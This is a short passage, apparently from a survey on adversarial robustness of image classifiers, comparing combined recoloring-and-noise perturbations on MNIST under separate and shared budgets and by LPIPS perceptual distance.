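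The two approaches can be compared roughly on MNIST, where both studies used the same limits and trained models against whichever kind of perturbation was stronger for each image. When each kind had its own full budget, Rowe and colleagues found that combining them gained 23 to 68 points over the stronger kind for each image, depending on the training settings and the noise attack. When the kinds shared one budget, the gain was 21 points. The models and attacks differ between the studies, but the gain clearly doesn't disappear when the budget is shared.

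Different kinds of perturbation can also be compared by how visibly they change an image. Laidlaw and Feizi varied the limits on recoloring and noise and measured the visible difference with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features that tracks human judgments. For a given success rate, combining the two produced a smaller distance than using either alone. Adding noise to recolored images increased the distance only slightly and sometimes reduced it. However, people may not find two changes equally noticeable even if their LPIPS distances are equal.
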